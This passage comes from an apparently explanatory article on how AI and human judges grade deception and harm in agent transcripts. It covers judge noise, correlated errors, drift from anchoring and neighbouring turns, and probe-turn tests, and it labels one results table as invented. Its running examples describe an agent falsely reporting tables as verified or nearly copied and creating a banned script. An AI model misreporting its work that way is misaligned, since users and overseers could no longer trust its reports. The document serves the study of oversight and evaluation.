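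Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested each judge's consistency with itself, using translations and paraphrases instead of identical reruns. GPT-4o-mini gave paraphrased advice the same safety label 98.9% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.13. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same label 84.8% of the time, with an alpha of 0.65. GPT-4o-mini rated nearly everything safe, so its consistency is weak evidence that it could tell safe advice from unsafe advice. Some paraphrases deliberately made a recommendation stronger or weaker, so a few of the changed labels may have been justified.

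People face the same difficulty. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 transcripts of customer-service agents. They agreed 65.0% of the time on whether the agent had followed company policy. After they met to align their criteria and judged the transcripts again, agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa stayed at 0.31 because both had become more likely to call an agent compliant, which also raised the agreement expected by chance.

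How consistently AI graders score agent transcripts also depends on the criterion. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), repeated gradings had an alpha of 0.93 for efficient execution and 0.91 for tool selection, but lower values for plan quality and logical consistency. Agreement on deception is probably closer to these lower values, because a grader has to interpret what the agent conveyed as well as what it did.

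### Clear cases and ambiguous cases

An agreement figure also depends on how many close calls the sample contains. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested agents that act for one person while talking to another, for example selling a car without revealing the lowest price the seller would accept. Three AI judges agreed on whether each of 60 transcripts from frontier models was harmful (kappa = 1.0). But Li and Shi had picked these transcripts because the answer was unambiguous, so the result is evidence that the judges recognise clear cases but doesn't show how they handle borderline ones.

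Two of the judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku, also graded a model with 8 billion parameters before and after training to make it more loyal. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.42 before the training and 0.08 after it, when the model's behaviour was more often borderline. GPT-5-mini graded an average of 47.8 of 108 test runs as harmful before training and 39.2 after, a statistically significant improvement (*p* = 0.011). Claude Haiku's averages were 42.6 and 41.4, which is no clear improvement (*p* = 0.75), so whether the training appeared to work depended on the judge.

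Li and Shi describe Claude Haiku as systematically more lenient. The totals before training fit that description, but after training Claude Haiku found slightly more harm than GPT-5-mini. Similar totals with a kappa near zero would mean that the judges flagged largely different runs, which comparing totals would not reveal.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) separated clear cases from ambiguous ones before testing any judge. They used agent transcripts that people had labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard. They counted a transcript as ambiguous if its two labels differed and as clear if they matched, and sampled 150 of each.

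They first reran each judge three times at temperature zero with an identical prompt. Depending on the judge, 0.7% to 6.8% of verdict pairs disagreed. They then reworded the safety policy by changing its syntax, substituting synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked that these versions meant the same as the original. Other rewrites deliberately changed the emphasis, for instance from "must not" to "should avoid".

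A flip was explainable if the transcript was ambiguous or the rewrite had changed the emphasis, and unreasonable if the transcript was clear and the rewrite meant the same. Across four small judges, 53% to 72% of flips were explainable and 18% to 43% were unreasonable. Some rewrites moved the exceptions, which may change which duty stands out, so Weng and colleagues treat the unreasonable range as an upper bound. Without those rewrites, 15% to 34% of flips were unreasonable.

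These shares come from a sample in which half the transcripts were ambiguous. In the full dataset only about 10% are, so clear transcripts would probably account for a larger share of the flips in ordinary use. Ordinary noise, as well as bad wording, may also cause flips. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 31% of flips were unreasonable, but the equivalent rewrites flipped no more verdicts than plain reruns did, so noise could explain all of them.

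An unreasonable flip can also correct a wrong verdict. In one example, an agent correctly refuses a clearly illegal request, but the judge calls the transcript unsafe on all three reruns. It switches to safe, apparently the right verdict, only when an irrelevant exception moves to the front of the policy.

### How many repeats make a majority stable?

If the noise is random, an evaluator can grade a turn several times and take the majority label. To measure how many repeats this takes, Yagubyan had the two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers of similar quality, 50 times per pair, then checked how often fewer runs gave the same majority as all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time.

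| Pairs of answers | Repeats for a 90% match | Repeats for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 easy pairs | 1 | 3 |
| 15 hard pairs | 15 | More than 50 |

A pair counted as hard if at least 10% of runs went against the majority. So the figure of 11 is an average over pairs that barely needed repeating and pairs for which 50 runs were too few. Yagubyan's abstract gives 15 repeats for the hard pairs, but that many achieve only a 90% match.

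These numbers don't transfer directly to harm labels. The judges compared the quality of two answers whose order varied between runs, so some flips came from the judges' preference for a position. The pattern does fit the noise model, in which the number of repeats needed depends on how far a turn is from the cut-off. For a turn at 0.65 with noise of 0.1, a single reading gives a flag 31% of the time, the majority of three readings 23%, and the majority of eleven 9%. If the evaluator averages the eleven scores before applying the cut-off, the figure falls to 5%, because labels discard how close each score was to the cut-off. For a turn exactly at the cut-off of 0.7, the chance of a flag stays at 50% regardless of the number of repeats.

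Grading every turn the same number of times therefore wastes effort on clear turns. Yagubyan suggests 5 to 10 runs to find the uncertain cases, then 20 to 50 runs on only those cases. Temperature zero reduces the number of runs needed in the first stage, since it lowered the minority share from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But it can also hide a borderline turn, because a judge that would split 55 to 45 at a normal temperature may give the same label every time at zero.

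Repeated gradings have to use the same saved transcript. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, reran the conversations five times. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced a different conversation on every run, even at temperature zero. The variation in the model's scores therefore includes real changes in its conduct, which matter but are not verdict drift.

### Why repetition does not cure a shared bias

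Averaging repeated gradings brings a score closer to the grader's typical score, which may differ from the score the rubric calls for. Suppose a turn should score 0.75, but the grader is lenient toward confident wording and typically gives it 0.65. With noise of 0.1 and a cut-off of 0.7, the grader wrongly passes the turn 69% of the time on a single reading. Taking the majority of eleven readings makes the label more stable but raises the error rate to 91%.

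Im found something close to this in 2,160 customer-service transcripts. A GPT-4.1-mini judge read each one twice and repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which checks the final state of the database, on only 56.2% of transcripts. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% on task correctness and wrongly failed 1.8%, measured against the human labels and weighted to represent all the transcripts.

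In 11 of the human-labelled transcripts, the agent made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. A stronger model passed six without the document. With the document, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the transcripts in which the agent had acted correctly.

A simple program that compared whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred also caught all 11. This is weak evidence for the program, because the definition of these cases included an unexpected change. Across all 53 transcripts in which people judged that the decision to change data was wrong, the program caught 24 and the benchmark's scoring caught 40, while the four versions of the GPT-4.1-mini judge caught between 6 and 9. Checks that use different evidence can therefore find errors that more readings by the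 same judge would miss.

Using several models is another way to look for independent errors, but models tend to fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this on a task where judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each item. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

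where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families had a correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 2.18 independent votes. On one dataset their majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%.

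Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of items. With this correlation, adding judges could never provide more than about 2.6 independent votes, because the formula approaches 1/*r*. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten open-weight judges that compared pairs of answers. The ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes.

Neither experiment involved harm labels, and the correlation may differ for them. But repeated readings by one judge share all of its fixed biases, so their errors should be more correlated than those of different models. If the correlation were 0.9, eleven readings would be equivalent to 1.1 independent votes.

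### Is there a correct cut-off?

An evaluator needs some idea of the correct label to call a stable label wrong, and turns near the cut-off may not have a correct label.

Suppose the migration agent has 40 tables to copy and knows how many are left when it tells the user, "The copying is almost finished." The report is fair if one table is left and plainly deceptive if all 40 are. Between these are 38 other versions of the turn, each with one more table left than the last. One more table hardly seems enough to make an honest report deceptive. But if it never is, the report is still honest with two tables left, then with three, and after 39 such steps, with nothing copied.

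This is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap because the ancient version removes grains of sand from one, grain by grain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* says the argument needs a finite series of values, ordered on the dimension that decides whether the word applies. It also notes that such arguments come in pairs. Here, the other argument would start from 40 uncopied tables, remove one at a time, and "prove" that the report is still deceptive with one table left.

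*Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth among the most popular answers. According to the epistemic theory, one of the steps does make the difference. Perhaps the report is deceptive with nine tables left and honest with eight, but nobody can discover the number. On this view, every turn has a correct label, although careful graders can miss it. Critics object that people give "almost finished" its meaning by using it, and nothing in their usage seems to favour nine over ten.

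Supervaluationists hold that a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings. The report is deceptive if it counts as deceptive on all of them, honest if it does on none, and neither if it does on only some. Each precise meaning has a boundary, so on each one some table makes the difference, but no single table does so on all of them. Critics find it hard to accept a boundary that exists but lies nowhere in particular. If the theory is right, some turns have no correct label, and a grader can't be mistaken about them. The strict and lenient labels that Weng and colleagues used work rather like two precise meanings, and a grader can be wrong only where the two labels match. A third label for unclear turns would fit this view well.

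Degree theorists say that the report becomes deceptive gradually. On their view, each claim that one more table makes no difference is almost true, and the small shortfalls from full truth add up over 39 steps. This view suits a score from 0 to 1 and makes the cut-off a decision about when to act. But someone still has to explain why the degree is 0.62 and not 0.63, which is the same problem of drawing a sharp line, on a finer scale. A turn score could also then mean a degree of truth, rather than severity or probability.

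There is also evidence that people shift the boundary between categories as they judge. Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, give the example of an age of exactly 65, which people call old when they compare it with an age one day greater and middle-aged when they compare it with an age one day less. This may be harmless in conversation, but in transcript grading it would give identical turns different labels.

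Evaluators can grade consistently without settling the philosophical question by choosing and publishing a cut-off, such as treating "almost finished" as deceptive when more than 10% of the tables are left. Such choices affect AI judges' verdicts. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. A thousand repeated gradings could show precisely where a judge starts to flag the report more often than not, but they would only measure how that judge applies that rubric, and the evaluator would still have to defend the cut-off.

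If no cut-off is uniquely correct, consistency can still require that graders get the two ends of the series right and apply the chosen cut-off to every transcript. It can also require that labels follow the order of the series, so a grader who flags the report with 12 tables left should also flag it with 13 if nothing else has changed. Nearly identical turns won't always get the same label, because any cut-off will separate two neighbours.

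Noise often breaks this last rule. For example, if two neighbouring turns have typical scores of 0.65 and 0.70, with noise of 0.1 and a cut-off of 0.7, an evaluator that grades each turn once will flag the milder turn and pass the worse one about 15% of the time. Averaging 16 gradings of each turn reduces this to about 1%.

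## How earlier turns change the label on a later one

Grading a turn repeatedly averages out random noise, but it can't correct a bias that shifts every score in the same direction. Earlier turns, and the scores a grader gave them, can cause this kind of bias.

Suppose the agent in the migration run writes "All tables are verified" at turn 14. The claim is borderline on its own because the agent compared the row counts but not the contents. If a tool result at turn 12 showed that even the row comparison had crashed, the agent knew the claim was false, and the grader should flag it. Suppose instead that turn 12 was uneventful, but the agent had exaggerated its copying speed at turn 5. That exaggeration has no bearing on what the agent verified, so a grader who flags turn 14 because turn 5 left a bad impression is departing from the rubric.

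This is label drift, a shift along a transcript or over time in the standard a grader applies to equivalent turns. An evaluator can distinguish it from justified use of context by asking whether the earlier turn changes the answer to a question in the rubric, such as what the agent knew, what the user had already learned or which rules applied. The crashed comparison changes what the agent knew, while the exaggerated speed doesn't change any of these answers.

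The distinction is harder to draw when scores express probability. An agent that lied at turn 5 may be more likely to be lying at turn 14, so a grader could reasonably raise the probability score for turn 14. The earlier lie doesn't make the later claim more serious, though, so a severity score should stay the same. If graders make this inference, turn 5 counts twice towards the verdict, once through its own score and once through turn 14's. The rubric should therefore state whether they may make it.

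Earlier scores are a simpler case. If the grader can already read turn 5, knowing that it was scored 0.8 adds no facts about turn 14.

Drift can be added to the noise model as a shift *b* in the turn's typical score:

*p* = Φ((*s* + *b* − *c*) / σ)

Drift, like noise, mostly affects borderline turns. With a cut-off of 0.7 and noise of 0.1, a turn with a typical score of 0.65 gets a flag in 31% of readings. Shifting the score up by 0.05 raises this to 50%, and shifting it down by 0.05 lowers it to 16%. For a turn with a typical score of 0.40, the same upward shift only raises the figure from 0.1% to 0.6%.

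Earlier turns can shift a later label through several mechanisms, which don't all push it in the same direction. The main experiments on these mechanisms used single answers, shuffled sentences, coloured dots, tweets and user prompts, not agent transcripts, so applying their results to transcripts is an inference. Xu and colleagues compared auditors with and without the full history of agent runs, but that history mixed relevant and irrelevant material, so the comparison can't separate drift from justified use of context.

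### Anchoring on an earlier score

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number seen just before, even if the number is uninformative. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. They answered 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. In transcript grading, anchoring would move later scores towards earlier ones.

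Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this on eight AI judges. The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also described the text as a revision, gave an attempt number and listed a randomly chosen "prior score" below 4. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures.

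| Judge | Change in average score (0–5 scale) | Cohen's *d* | Change in share accepted, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Cohen's *d* divides the change in the average by the typical spread of the scores. For seven of the eight judges (all but Llama-3.1-8B), the 95% interval for the change in score lay entirely below zero. The changes in acceptance for the last two judges are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

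Gemma's average score moved much less than Llama-3.2-3B's, but its acceptance rate fell further. A shift changes more labels when more scores lie near the cut-off, so an evaluator who checks only average scores can miss drift in the labels.

The size of the prior score sometimes made little difference. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without the extra information and 4.36 with it, and the result was nearly the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. A record of failure seems to have been enough to lower the score. But on one summary, GPT-4.1's scores did rise with the prior score, as ordinary anchoring would predict.

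Earlier labels can also act as anchors, pulling a model's new label toward them. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort messages from a compliance system into three classes, with human labels as the reference. On 219 messages, they added a wrong label to the prompt and presented it as the earlier result, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages that GPT-4.1 had classified correctly without this label, it switched 17 to the wrong class that the prompt suggested. They also tested 222 other messages that an earlier classifier had got wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see that classifier's label, and 11.3% when it did.

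Warning the judge to ignore the extra information worked in one test and failed in another. With a warning, the wrong labels no longer reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy on the messages. But on the summary, its score fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Requiring the judge to analyse each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63 points.

The closest match in transcript grading is a judge that scores 20 turns in one conversation and can still see its earlier scores. GPT-4.1's shift is about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of that size towards a flag would raise the flag rate for a turn at 0.65 from 31% to 63%. It is uncertain whether the shift would be that large, because the experiment measured the combined effect of the revision note, the attempt number and the score. Its numerical anchors were also all failing scores, so it doesn't show whether a long series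 of clean scores makes a judge more lenient. The effect was much weaker for code reviews (an average drop of 0.05) than for factual answers (0.34), so it may be smaller on turns that the judge can check against a tool result.

Showing earlier scores may help a grader stay consistent. Kapetanovic and colleagues mention research on human raters in which earlier scores helped to calibrate noisy ratings. A grader who sees that "checked" received 0.5 at turn 3 may find it easier to give the same wording 0.5 at turn 15. But if the score at turn 3 was wrong, the grader is likely to repeat the error. Worked examples in the rubric can provide the same reference point without that risk.

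### Assimilation to neighbouring turns, or contrast with them

The turns around a borderline one can affect its label even when no scores are visible. With assimilation, the grader judges a turn to be more like its neighbours than it is, so a mild overstatement would look worse after a serious lie. With contrast, the grader judges the turn to be less like its neighbours than it is, so the same overstatement would look trivial after the lie and glaring after ten scrupulous reports. Research on people has found both effects, so an evaluator can't assume which one will occur.

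Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) provide some evidence on AI graders in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They drew harmful and harmless sentences at random from collections of social media posts and Wikipedia comments, and combined them into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens. Three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to identify the harmful sentences by number. The sentences were unrelated, so the ones around a given sentence provided no good reason to label it differently.

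As a baseline, the models judged each sentence alone. LLaMA-3 flagged 37.5% of the comments in a dataset where only 10.8% were toxic. It caught 98.4% of the toxic comments, but fewer than a third of its flags were correct. When it read the sentences as a list, it flagged a number much closer to the true one but missed more of the harmful sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but not identify which ones.

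They then varied the share of harmful sentences from 5% to 50%. As the share rose, the models caught a larger proportion of the harmful sentences but became worse at recognising the harmless ones. When they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models caught fewer of the harmful ones. Both results fit assimilation, since the models flagged more readily when a larger share of the surrounding sentences was harmful.

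Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rises as harm becomes more common even when the grader's standard is constant, so not every change in these results is drift. Suppose a grader always catches 80% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Its precision is 30% when 5% of sentences are harmful and 89% when half are. Recall, the share of harmful sentences that the grader catches, doesn't depend on how common harm is in this way, so the changes in recall are better evidence that the standard changed.

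When 5% to 10% of the sentences were harmful, LLaMA-3 did slightly better overall judging them in lists than one at a time on two of the three datasets, because it raised fewer false alarms. When 25% or more were harmful, judging them one at a time was better. Most agent transcripts probably contain few harmful turns, so grading turns in isolation could produce many false flags.

In 1,500-token lists where 25% of the sentences were harmful, LLaMA-3 caught the most harmful sentences when they were all in the first third and the fewest when they were all in the last third. If this carries over to agent transcripts, a judge that labels a whole transcript in one pass would be most likely to miss misconduct near the end, where agents usually write their final reports.

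That conclusion still needs testing on transcripts. Turns in a real run refer to each other, which could make late misconduct easier to notice. The two ways of judging also used different instructions. The models answered yes or no for single sentences but had to write out the numbers for a list, so some of the missed sentences may come from the difficulty of producing a complete list. All three models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier.

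### A standard that widens when bad cases become rare

Contrast can also build up over hundreds of cases. In the first study in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 people judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue side of the range. For some participants, this share then fell to 6%, and by the end they called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. When the share stayed at 50%, participants' judgments hardly changed.

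In a study closer to transcript grading, 84 students approved or rejected 240 research proposals. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical, a third ambiguous and a third acceptable. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. When the share of unethical proposals fell to about 4%, the students rejected ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start. The effect was statistically clear (*b* = 5.10, 95% interval 3.09 to 7.10). The coefficient is a three-way interaction on a log-odds scale, so it doesn't translate directly into a number of extra rejections.

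The shift still appeared when Levari and colleagues told participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told participants to judge the same colour the same way throughout. Offering $10 to the five most consistent people reduced the shift (from *b* = 21.98 to 15.34) but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common, participants counted a narrower range of colours as blue.

This predicts that human graders will flag more mild turns after a long stretch of good conduct. Suppose a team reads 200 transcripts from an old model and then 200 from a new one that lies half as often. As serious lies become rarer, the graders may start to flag overstatements that they passed in the first batch, and the new model will look less improved than it is. Mixing the two sets in random order protects the comparison by spreading the drift over both models, but the labels still drift.

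Other research has found the opposite effect. People who search for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage scans, tend to miss more of them and flag fewer ambiguous items. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback is one reason for the contradiction. They had 51 participants judge whether dots were blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, participants called fewer ambiguous dots blue if they learned after each answer whether it was right, and more if they didn't. In a pilot, the shift was 1.2 standard deviations with feedback and 0.6 in the other direction without it.

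Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are rarely saying yes and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. The caution can also outlast the feedback. In a second experiment, with shapes instead of colours, people who had just finished the feedback condition did not widen their standard when the feedback stopped.

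Graders rarely learn the correct label for each turn, so their standard seems more likely to widen than to narrow. It could narrow in a team whose supervisor regularly corrects false flags. Experience may matter too. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more inclined to diagnose a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were more inclined to do so when fractures were common, although the evidence for this difference was modest (*p* = 0.04). *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found widening, as Levari and colleagues did, but the effects were small.

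An AI judge that grades each transcript in a fresh call has no record of how common bad conduct was in previous ones, so this drift could only arise within a single transcript. Even there, the results from random lists of sentences suggest the opposite effect, with fewer flags when harm was rare. Human and AI graders' labels might therefore diverge as they read a transcript in which bad conduct becomes rarer.

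### Fatigue and runs of identical labels

A tired grader may start to repeat the previous label. This would cause missed flags near the end of a mostly clean transcript and false flags in one full of misconduct.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every label in a project where three native speakers of Setswana judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. After a training round, the annotators labeled seven batches of about 500 tweets each. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa that assumes chance labels would be spread evenly over the categories, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Meanwhile, the average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets to 1.7–1.9. The increase was steady for two annotators and weaker for the third.

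Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot" labelling. But run length also depends on the mix of labels. If each label occurs independently with share *p*ᵢ, the average run has length

1 / (1 − Σ*p*ᵢ²)

The final dataset contains 520 positive, 1,445 negative and 1,489 neutral tweets. In random order, tweets in these proportions would produce runs of the same label averaging 1.62 tweets, even if every annotator were fully attentive. The observed values fall both above and below 1.62, so a change in the mix of tweets between batches could explain some of the growth.

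The problem is far worse for harm labels. If a grader flags 2% of turns at random, clean runs last about 50 turns on average and flagged runs about one, so the overall average is about 25. Real misconduct also tends to cluster, which makes runs even longer. An evaluator who wants to use run length as a warning sign should have graders label the same turns in a different order. Fatigue is a likely cause if long runs appear whenever a grader has been working for an hour, and the transcript is a likely cause if they appear on the same turns regardless of order.

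Working speed was a poor warning sign of disagreement. The annotators' typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that drop came while agreement was still high, and they disagreed no more on tweets they labeled quickly than on others.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three people labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labels came within a minute and 0.65 when they came more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a similar state of mind and that their standards have had less time to diverge. But the early batches had both the shortest gaps and the freshest annotators, so freshness may explain part of the difference. Falling agreement also doesn't show which way standards drifted, since one annotator may have become stricter while another became more lenient.

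### When context should move a label but doesn't

A grader can also leave a label unchanged when relevant earlier material should change it. In the invented server run, creating an empty script was wrong only because the agent had read a notice that banned new scripts. A grader that already firmly believes an empty script is harmless may pass the turn despite the notice.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, measured this kind of rigidity in 13 AI judges. Most of their tests asked whether a user's request was safe, and one used models' responses. They first gave the judges explanations of potentially unfamiliar terms. For 194 English requests that involved slang or events from after July 2024, an explanation raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06. For 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese,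 explanations did not consistently help, probably because most judges already knew the terms. Judges changed their labels more often when a request contained rare words, which suggests that context has more influence when a model knows little about the subject.

They also shuffled the explanations, so that each request came with one written for another. Performance barely changed, which is mild evidence against drift from irrelevant text. But an F1 score can stay the same while labels change in both directions, and the judges that changed the most labels after relevant explanations also tended to change the most after irrelevant ones.

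The judges were most clearly rigid when Alloula and colleagues changed the safety policy. One new policy treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their labels to follow the new policies, but on average they changed only about 5%. They were also about as accurate without the original policy in the prompt as with it, so they may have been relying all along on what they had learned in training.

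The judges understood the instructions. When the prompt asked them to sort requests into "1" and "2" under the same definitions, without mentioning safety, they followed policy changes more than twice as well. Most could also apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge is also more vulnerable to wrong or irrelevant information.

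These results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, whose judges changed many verdicts when the policy became more lenient. But the Weng sample contained many transcripts that should be labeled differently under the two standards, so more labels should have changed. It also consisted of agent transcripts, and judges may have weaker prior beliefs about an agent's actions than about requests involving violence or self-harm. If so, rigidity would be a smaller problem for unusual tool calls than for familiar kinds of harm.

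### Measuring drift with probe turns

The mechanisms can push in opposite directions, so the flag rate can stay stable even when the standard shifts. An evaluator can test the standard directly by placing the same turn, called a probe turn, at several positions or in several transcripts. Its content never changes, so any systematic change in its label comes from its surroundings.

The probe has to be self-contained. "All tables are verified" doesn't work on its own, because its label depends on what the agent saw earlier. If the probe includes the tool result the claim is based on, and no other turn mentions those tables, the rest of the transcript doesn't affect the correct label. Most probes should be near the cut-off, where a small shift in grading is visible. A few clear cases in each direction will show whether the grader is still applying the rubric at all.

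The evaluator places the probe early in one copy of the transcript, in the middle of another and late in a third, for example at positions 3, 10 and 18 in a 20-turn run. If one copy contained all three, the grader might recognise the repeated turn and reuse its label.

A late probe has different neighbours from an early one, so a difference in their labels could come from position or from the neighbours. To separate the two, the evaluator shuffles the irrelevant turns and grades the probe in many orders. Only turns that don't depend on each other can move, because otherwise the agent could appear to read a file before creating it. If too few turns can move, the evaluator can substitute harmless turns from another run. To test for assimilation and contrast, the evaluator keeps the probe at the same position and compares its label with mild neighbours to its label with severe ones.

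The grader then labels each version with and without the earlier scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that isolating the effect of a score would require a matched prompt with an irrelevant number in its place, so a third condition could show, for instance, the length of each turn. The earlier scores should be random and include both high and low values, because the grader's own scores would reflect real differences between the turns.

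At least one version should include an earlier turn that ought to change the label, because otherwise a judge that ignores earlier turns would pass the test.

| Mechanism | Expected labels on a borderline probe |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | More flags with high severity scores in view, fewer with low ones |
| Assimilation | More flags among severe neighbours |
| Contrast | Fewer flags among severe neighbours |
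| Widening standard | More flags late in a series whose bad turns have become rare |
| Fatigue | Late labels that repeat the previous or most common label |
| Rigid prior beliefs | No change, even after a turn that should change the label |

A regression summarises the results. In a simple version, *y* is 1 if the grader flags the probe and 0 if not:

*y* = αᵢ + β × position + γ × scores + δ × (position × scores) + error

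Position is 0 for early, 1 for middle and 2 for late. "Scores" is 1 when earlier scores are visible and 0 otherwise. αᵢ is a fixed effect, a separate baseline for each probe, so the regression compares each probe only with itself. β is the change in the flag rate per step in position when scores are hidden, and δ is the additional change per step when they are visible.

The fixed effects matter because agents may behave worse late in a run, for example when they are running out of time. In a regression of ordinary labels on position, this would look like drift. Levari and colleagues controlled for the same problem by including each item's colour or rated ethicality in their model, as well as its place in the series. They also let each participant have a different starting standard and a different rate of change. An evaluator with several graders should do the same.

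### An invented set of results

The numbers below are invented. An AI judge grades three probes 100 times at each position, in shuffled orders and with a new call each time. In the versions with visible scores, every earlier turn has a severity score of 0.8, whatever it contains. The last row repeats the first probe in a transcript where the user says at turn 1 that "checked" means comparing every row.

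| Probe | Scores hidden: early / middle / late | Scores visible: early / middle / late |
|---|---|---|
| "Checked", after comparing only row counts | 31 / 34 / 40 | 33 / 45 / 58 |
| "Almost finished", with a quarter of the tables left | 18 / 22 / 27 | 19 / 31 / 43 |
| Accurate progress report | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| "Checked", after the user has defined the word | 38 / 41 / 44 | 41 / 52 / 62 |

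For the two borderline probes in the first two rows, the regression estimates that the flag rate rises by 4.5 percentage points per step with scores hidden and 12.25 with scores visible, so β is 4.5 and δ is 7.75. From early to late, the average flag rate rises by 9 points with scores hidden and 24.5 with scores visible. In the late position, making the scores visible adds 17 points.

The effect of the scores is much larger than random variation between gradings would produce. The 9-point rise is less certain, because its standard error is about 4.5 points. More gradings of the same two probes would make that figure more precise, but the evaluator needs more probes to find out whether other borderline turns drift in the same way. Kapetanovic and colleagues had 185,271 usable scores, but treated their 20 texts as the sample when calculating uncertainty.

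Flags on the accurate report hardly change, so an evaluator who tested only clear cases would have concluded that the judge was stable. The last row shows that the judge also responds more to meaningless scores than to the user's own words. Once the user has defined "checked" as comparing every row, the claim is plainly false, and the judge should flag it nearly every time. In the late position with scores hidden, the definition raises the number of flags only from 40 to 44, while the meaningless scores raise it from 40 to 58.

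Hiding the scores would remove most of this drift with no downside, because the judge could still read every earlier turn. Hiding the earlier turns as well would probably remove the rest, but the judge would then lack the user's definition of "checked".

If an inserted probe's style or subject doesn't match the rest of the run, the mismatch itself may affect the grader's label. To check for this, the evaluator can leave one of the agent's own turns in place and replace only the irrelevant turns before it. This shows whether the label depends on history that should not matter, but it can't test different positions.

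## Taking the worst turn, the average or the count

Even if a grader's standard never shifts, two simple aggregation rules can give opposite verdicts on the same scores. In a transcript of *n* turns, let *x*ₜ be the severity score of turn *t*, from 0 to 1. The label *y*ₜ is 1 if the score reaches the cut-off *c* and 0 if it doesn't.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Any flag | Adverse verdict if Σ*y*ₜ ≥ 1 |
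| At least *k* flags | Adverse verdict if Σ*y*ₜ ≥ *k* |
| Share flagged | Σ*y*ₜ / *n* |
| Maximum | The highest *x*ₜ |
| Minimum | The lowest *x*ₜ |
| Mean | Σ*x*ₜ / *n* |
| Recency-weighted mean | Σ*w*ₜ*x*ₜ / Σ*w*ₜ, where the weight *w*ₜ grows with *t* |

The first two rules return a verdict, but the other five return a number, so the evaluator has to choose a second cut-off for the transcript. If that cut-off equals the one for turns, taking the maximum gives the same verdicts as "any flag", because at least one turn reaches *c* if and only if the highest-scoring turn does.

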